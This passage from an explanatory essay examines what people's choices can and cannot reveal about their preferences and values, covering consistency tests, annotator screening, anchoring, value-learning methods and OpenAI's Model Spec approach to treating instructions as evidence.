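| Prediction | Maya will order soup on Tuesday | Correct predictions of orders that the developers held back, beating a simple rule | A simple rule predicts just as well |
| Ranking | In this canteen, Maya prefers soup to salad | A high consistency score on a test that random choosers usually fail | Random choosers score about as well |
| Strength | Maya much prefers soup to salad | A tested error model, or choices between gambles that fit expected utility | Careless choices could explain the same percentages |
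| Transfer | Maya would also prefer soup elsewhere | Correct predictions after the setting changes | Another reward fits the old setting equally well but not the new one |
| Value | Soup gives Maya what she cares about | Evidence of her beliefs and mistakes from outside the choices | Opposite values, with different errors, explain the same orders |

The claims generally get harder to support from top to bottom, but the order isn't strict. For example, Maya's ranking of soup and salad could carry over to a restaurant even if nobody knows how strong her preference is.

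To test predictions, the developers can fit a model to some of Maya's orders and check it against the rest, but they also need a simple rule to compare it with. If she has soup on 70 per cent of days, guessing soup every day is right 70 per cent of the time, so a utility function that gets 71 per cent adds almost nothing. With the American grocery records, always guessing the most expensive basket on the menu would have predicted choices better than the rankings economists inferred.

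Saying that Maya prefers soup to salad implies that her choices follow a stable order. A high CCEI is evidence of such an order only if the menus gave her a real chance to contradict herself. Most of the Stanford Basket households scored well, for example, but the permutation test could rule out random choice for only a minority of them. Consistent choices can also leave some options unranked, so the developers should report only the comparisons that are the same under every well-fitting utility function.

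The developers could estimate how strongly Maya prefers soup from how often she picks it, but a strong preference with careless choices can produce the same percentages as a weak preference with careful ones. Most error models also treat mistakes as pure noise, but Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and Garagnani (2025) point out in *Noise and Bias* that rules of thumb often bias economic decisions systematically as well as adding noise.

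Choices between gambles avoid this problem only for people who maximize expected utility. Echenique, Imai and Saito found that many participants in three large experiments made choices that fit utility maximization but not expected utility. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) reports an experiment with 75 decisions about lotteries, in which 26 per cent of participants were perfectly consistent throughout. Of those, 65 per cent, or about 17 per cent of all participants, also maximized expected utility perfectly.

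Transfer is harder to establish. Maya may order soup only because its counter has the shortest queue, but her orders will look like a taste for soup until the canteen moves the counter. If the reward can take any form, some reward fits whatever she does, so records from one setting can't rule out the queue as the reason. The developers need to see what she orders after the move. A good consistency score from another setting can't replace that evidence, since Chen and colleagues found that shoppers' scores in an experiment didn't predict their scores in the supermarket.

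To say what Maya values, the developers also need to know what she believes. She may order soup because she wrongly thinks it is low in salt. Armstrong and Mindermann's argument implies that the developers can't learn this from her orders alone, however many they have. But she could explain why she orders soup, or the developers could see whether she orders something else after reading the label.

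### What a pass is worth

Developers who screen annotators for consistency want to know how likely it is that someone who passes has a stable ranking. Call such a person a maximizer if the ranking reflects what they like. Let m be the share of maximizers in the population, s the probability that a maximizer passes, and r the probability that anyone else passes. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a person who passes is a maximizer is

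m × s / [m × s + (1 − m) × r].

Suppose that half of people are maximizers, who pass a transitivity test 95 per cent of the time, and that everyone else answers at random. If each person compares three options in pairs, random answerers pass 75 per cent of the time. The probability that someone who passes is a maximizer is then 0.475/(0.475 + 0.375), or 0.56, which is only slightly above the initial 0.5. With six options, random answerers pass only 2.2 per cent of the time, and the probability rises to 0.98.

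Passing the test multiplies the odds that someone is a maximizer by s/r, which is about 1.3 with three options and 43 with six. If no two questions are linked, as in much training data, everyone passes and the odds don't change.

The result also depends on the other assumptions:

| Assumptions | After a pass with three options | After a pass with six options |
|---|---|---|
| Half are maximizers, the rest answer at random | 0.56 | 0.98 |
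| A quarter are maximizers, the rest answer at random | 0.30 | 0.94 |
| A tenth are maximizers, the rest answer at random | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Half are maximizers, a quarter answer at random, a quarter follow a rule that always passes | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Half are maximizers who get each judgement wrong 5.3% of the time, the rest answer at random | 0.56 | 0.96 |

Nobody knows the true share of maximizers. The lottery experiment in which 26 per cent of participants were perfectly consistent offers a rough check, since people answering at random would almost never pass a test with that many decisions. A quarter may therefore be more realistic than half if we count only people who are always consistent. The share would be higher if we included people who have a stable ranking but occasionally slip.

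The most worrying case is the table's fourth row, in which a quarter of annotators always pick the longer response. They never contradict themselves, because they consistently rank responses by length. Asking more questions helps to exclude annotators who answer randomly but not these, so the probability can never rise above about 0.66. Gauthier and colleagues quote an earlier warning that there are "many alternatives to rational choice models and no obvious benchmark". A developer who calculates power against random answers is considering only one of those alternatives, and it is among the easiest to detect.

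In the last row, maximizers make occasional mistakes. An error rate of 5.3 per cent per judgement gives the 95 per cent pass rate with three options. But six options require 15 judgements, and at the same error rate only 59 per cent of maximizers would pass. A pass is still strong evidence, since someone who passes with six options has a 96 per cent chance of being a maximizer. A failure is weaker evidence than before, because someone who fails has a 30 per cent chance of being a maximizer with six options, compared with 17 per cent with three. A developer who wanted to keep the maximizers and discarded everyone who failed the six-option test would lose about two-fifths of them.

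The test can also fail people who are indifferent between options. More than half of the perfectly consistent participants in the lottery experiment were indifferent between some options, and the researchers could often classify them correctly only by allowing for indifference. Someone who likes two responses equally may pick a different one each time, and will be marked as inconsistent if the test counts every change of answer as a contradiction.

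### Consistent for the wrong reasons

The same choices can be explained in more than one way, as with the annotator who prefers longer responses. Halevy and Mayraz point out that people who choose consistently behave as if they were maximizing utility, but also as if they were following a decision rule. Choices alone don't show which description is closer to how they decide. In Halevy and Mayraz's experiment, participants therefore made ten investment decisions one at a time and designed a rule to handle ten others, then chose which method to use for the last ten. That final choice shows who wants to use a rule, which the investments alone could not.

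A rule that someone follows when making choices can be good evidence of their values, as when they always divide money equally because they think it is fair. A rule is misleading when it depends on something the person wouldn't care about if they noticed it.

Developers can look for such rules by changing features that shouldn't matter. They could pad a response with sentences that add nothing and see whether the annotator now prefers it. They could also randomize which response appears on the left. An annotator who always picks the left one will then contradict themselves about as often as someone flipping a coin, and a test with six responses will detect a contradiction 98 per cent of the time.

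A similar check showed that GPT-3.5 became much less consistent when the prices in its budget choices were presented the other way round. Chen and colleagues calculated that 99.9 per cent of random choosers would violate GARP on the standard test, so exact consistency would multiply the odds that a chooser is a maximizer rather than random by about 950. The test's high power ruled out random choice, but not a pattern that depended on the format.

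Rule-based explanations need limits too. If a person can switch freely between "pick the left one" and "pick the right one", those two rules can reproduce any set of pairwise answers. A researcher who wants to show that someone follows rules therefore has to say in advance which rules are allowed and when each applies.

Choices influenced by an arbitrary number can also be orderly. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked students to treat the last two digits of their social security number as a price and say whether they would pay it for products such as wine, chocolates and a keyboard. The students then stated the most they would pay for each. Those with higher numbers offered much more, yet their offers for related products were sensibly ordered. For example, most students offered more for the better of two wines, whatever their number.

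Anchoring is a bigger threat to claims about how strongly people prefer one option to another than to claims about which option they prefer. Suppose a student would pay $10 for one wine and $15 for a better one when anchored on a low number, but $30 and $45 when anchored on a high one. The ranking stays the same, but the gap between the wines grows from $5 to $15. An observer who sees only one session can't tell that the amounts are arbitrary.

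The starting number in a pricing question can affect rankings when money is one of the options. A student might prefer keeping $20 to buying the better wine after seeing a low number, but prefer the wine after seeing a high one. Developers can test for this contradiction by repeating the questions with a different starting number. This anchoring effect may be smaller than it first seemed, because Drew Fudenberg, David Levine and Zacharias Maniadis found only weak anchoring for ordinary goods in 2012.

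### Predicting people who are inconsistent

A system that only has to predict choices may not need them to be consistent, as one student in Tversky's gambling experiment shows. The student's preferences across five pairs of gambles formed a cycle, and the student expressed them 75, 85, 80, 85 and 85 per cent of the time. An observer who predicted the more common choice for each pair would be right 82 per cent of the time on average. Any ranking of the gambles gets at least one pair the wrong way round, and the best ranking is right only 72 per cent of the time.

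For forecasting alone, developers should use whatever predicts best, and they don't need to test for rationality. But an assistant also has to act. If it orders lunch for someone whose preferences form a cycle, it can predict which of any two meals they would choose and still not know which to order from the full menu. Its actions can also change what people choose. If it puts the predicted favourite at the top of the menu, people may choose that meal more often, which would make its predictions more accurate even if people like the food no better.

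A system can predict a person's choices accurately and still give bad advice. It is easy to predict that a smoker will buy cigarettes, but if the smoker is trying to quit, an assistant that orders them in advance makes quitting harder. Testing consistency matters most when a system will use its estimates to choose among options the person has never compared.

### Several values, or changing ones

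Inconsistent choices may accurately reflect conflicting values. Someone who cares about both honesty and kindness might prefer a blunt answer on Monday and a gentle answer to the same question on Tuesday because they haven't decided how much of one value to give up for the other. A person can sincerely hold both values without being able to rank every pair of answers.

Economists would call this an incomplete preference, and a well-designed test can provide evidence of it. *Ever since Ellsberg* explains that someone who maximizes a complete preference satisfies the weak axiom, even if the preference isn't transitive. With three goods, a person can satisfy the weak axiom and still violate GARP, in which case transitivity is the likely problem. If two of a person's choices conflict directly, the problem is completeness.

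In the experiment with three risky accounts, every student who violated GARP had at least one direct conflict. This fits the idea that the students hadn't settled how to trade one thing against another. But a careless choice or a change of mind between rounds can also create a direct conflict, so the pattern doesn't establish that the students held several values.

AI researchers have begun to model each value separately. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give each value its own reward function. For a driver, one function might score routes for speed and another for comfort. A set of weights, which can differ between people, describes how much each value matters. The researchers tested their method on two simulations, one about firefighters and one about route choice on a road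 network based on Shanghai's.

This is more informative than a single score because it separates what a value means from how much someone cares about it. A developer could learn that two drivers agree about which routes are comfortable but differ in how much comfort matters to them. However, the method needs a list of relevant values from the start, and it has difficulty when values are correlated. If every fast route is also comfortable, a developer can't tell from a driver's choices whether the driver cares about speed or comfort. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues found that such correlations made the route problem harder.

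The method also doesn't explain why one person's choices conflict. If a driver gives speed a weight of 0.7 and comfort a weight of 0.3, each route gets one total score, and always picking the highest total never violates transitivity. Inconsistent choices require the weights to change, but a model whose weights can change with every choice fits almost anything. Developers would need to specify when the weights change, for example by allowing different weights on workdays and weekends.

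Changes over time are easier to test. If someone's choices are consistent within January and within June, but the two sets conflict, a lasting change of taste would explain this well. The researcher should compare the result with random splits of the same choices, as in the study of Chinese supermarket shoppers, where seasonal tastes explained little of the inconsistency.

If a person's values have changed, a single utility function fitted to the whole record describes neither the old values nor the new ones. Giving recent choices more weight helps, but it doesn't show whether the person would endorse the change. Someone who has just started gambling heavily may have discovered something they enjoy or may be developing an addiction, and more recent data won't distinguish the two.

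### Are preferences the right target?

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton, 2024) argues that preferences leave out much of what values contain, that some options may be impossible to compare, and that rational people need not maximize expected utility. On this view, even perfectly consistent choices would be the wrong target. The paper proposes that AI systems instead follow standards suited to their social roles and negotiated by the people those systems affect.

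A maths student may consistently prefer being given the answer to being shown how to find it, and would pass any test of consistency. But a good tutor often has to explain the method, and the student's preference doesn't change the purpose of tutoring. A reward score also leaves out the reason for a preference. Two replies might both score 8, one because it is clear and the other because it flatters the student.

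Defenders of preferences can answer that people also rely on preferences when they set standards. If three groups negotiate over a tutor's rules, their votes on the rules can form the same cycles as their votes on individual replies. Preferences also provide a check on the standards. If students and their parents keep rejecting tutoring that follows the rules, the rules may be wrong.

This answer shows that preferences are useful evidence, but not that satisfying them is the goal. People can often agree on a rule while disagreeing about the reasons for it, and the rule doesn't have to rank every possible reply. For example, a tutor who must not lie to students can still choose among many honest replies. The objection therefore most weakens the claim that a fitted utility function represents what someone values. Predictions and limited rankings can still be valid, and developers could use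 both to judge how well a standard is working.

### What OpenAI treats as evidence

OpenAI's current guidance for its models gives more weight to what people ask for than to what their past choices imply. In October 2026, the company revised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. Within the limits OpenAI sets, its models should treat instructions as usually the clearest signal of what people value.

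Evidence other than choices counts as well. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), a new subsection of the spec covers how conversations, memories and other context should inform a model's understanding of what people prefer. But some conclusions need stronger evidence than others. For example, users can ask a model to argue for a particular perspective, but the model should not infer that they want this merely because it thinks they would like to hear it.

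*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), quotes a passage about users who might later regret a request, such as help with an angry email. The model can mention this possibility and help the user think it over, but it should not act as if the user had already made the choice it expects them to make. In terms of the five claims, OpenAI allows a model to use a prediction as a reason to raise a question, but not as proof of what the person values.

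Checking with the user before acting on a prediction is a sensible way to handle weak evidence. If the prediction is wrong, checking usually takes only a few seconds of the user's time, while quietly rewriting or withholding an email overrides what the user wanted. Checking also produces evidence that past choices don't provide, because the user can say which of two conflicting wishes they stand by.

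Instructions have weaknesses too. People give them at a particular moment, in response to a particular screen, so wording and arbitrary starting numbers can influence instructions as they influence other choices. Instructions can also conflict with each other or rest on false beliefs. Their main advantage is that they can include a reason. From "Order the soup because I need to eat less salt," an assistant can work out what to do if the soup turns out to be salty, which it could not do from three months of soup orders alone.

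OpenAI's reasons for relying on instructions are partly about who should decide. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which came before the October revision, explains that OpenAI's models follow a chain of command instead of pursuing the benefit of humanity on their own. If they chose which instructions to obey according to OpenAI's view of what is good for society, the company would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". This argument would apply even if a model could infer people's values accurately, because being right about what someone wants doesn't by itself give a system permission to act on it.

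The guidance is less helpful when the evidence conflicts. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new examples, several considerations already support the same answer, so they help little with difficult cases. A harder case would be a user who has asked for salad every day for a month, has told the assistant to help them eat less meat, and now orders a steak. The order is clear, but the steak could be a treat, a change of mind or a lapse, and the user's past choices fit all three.
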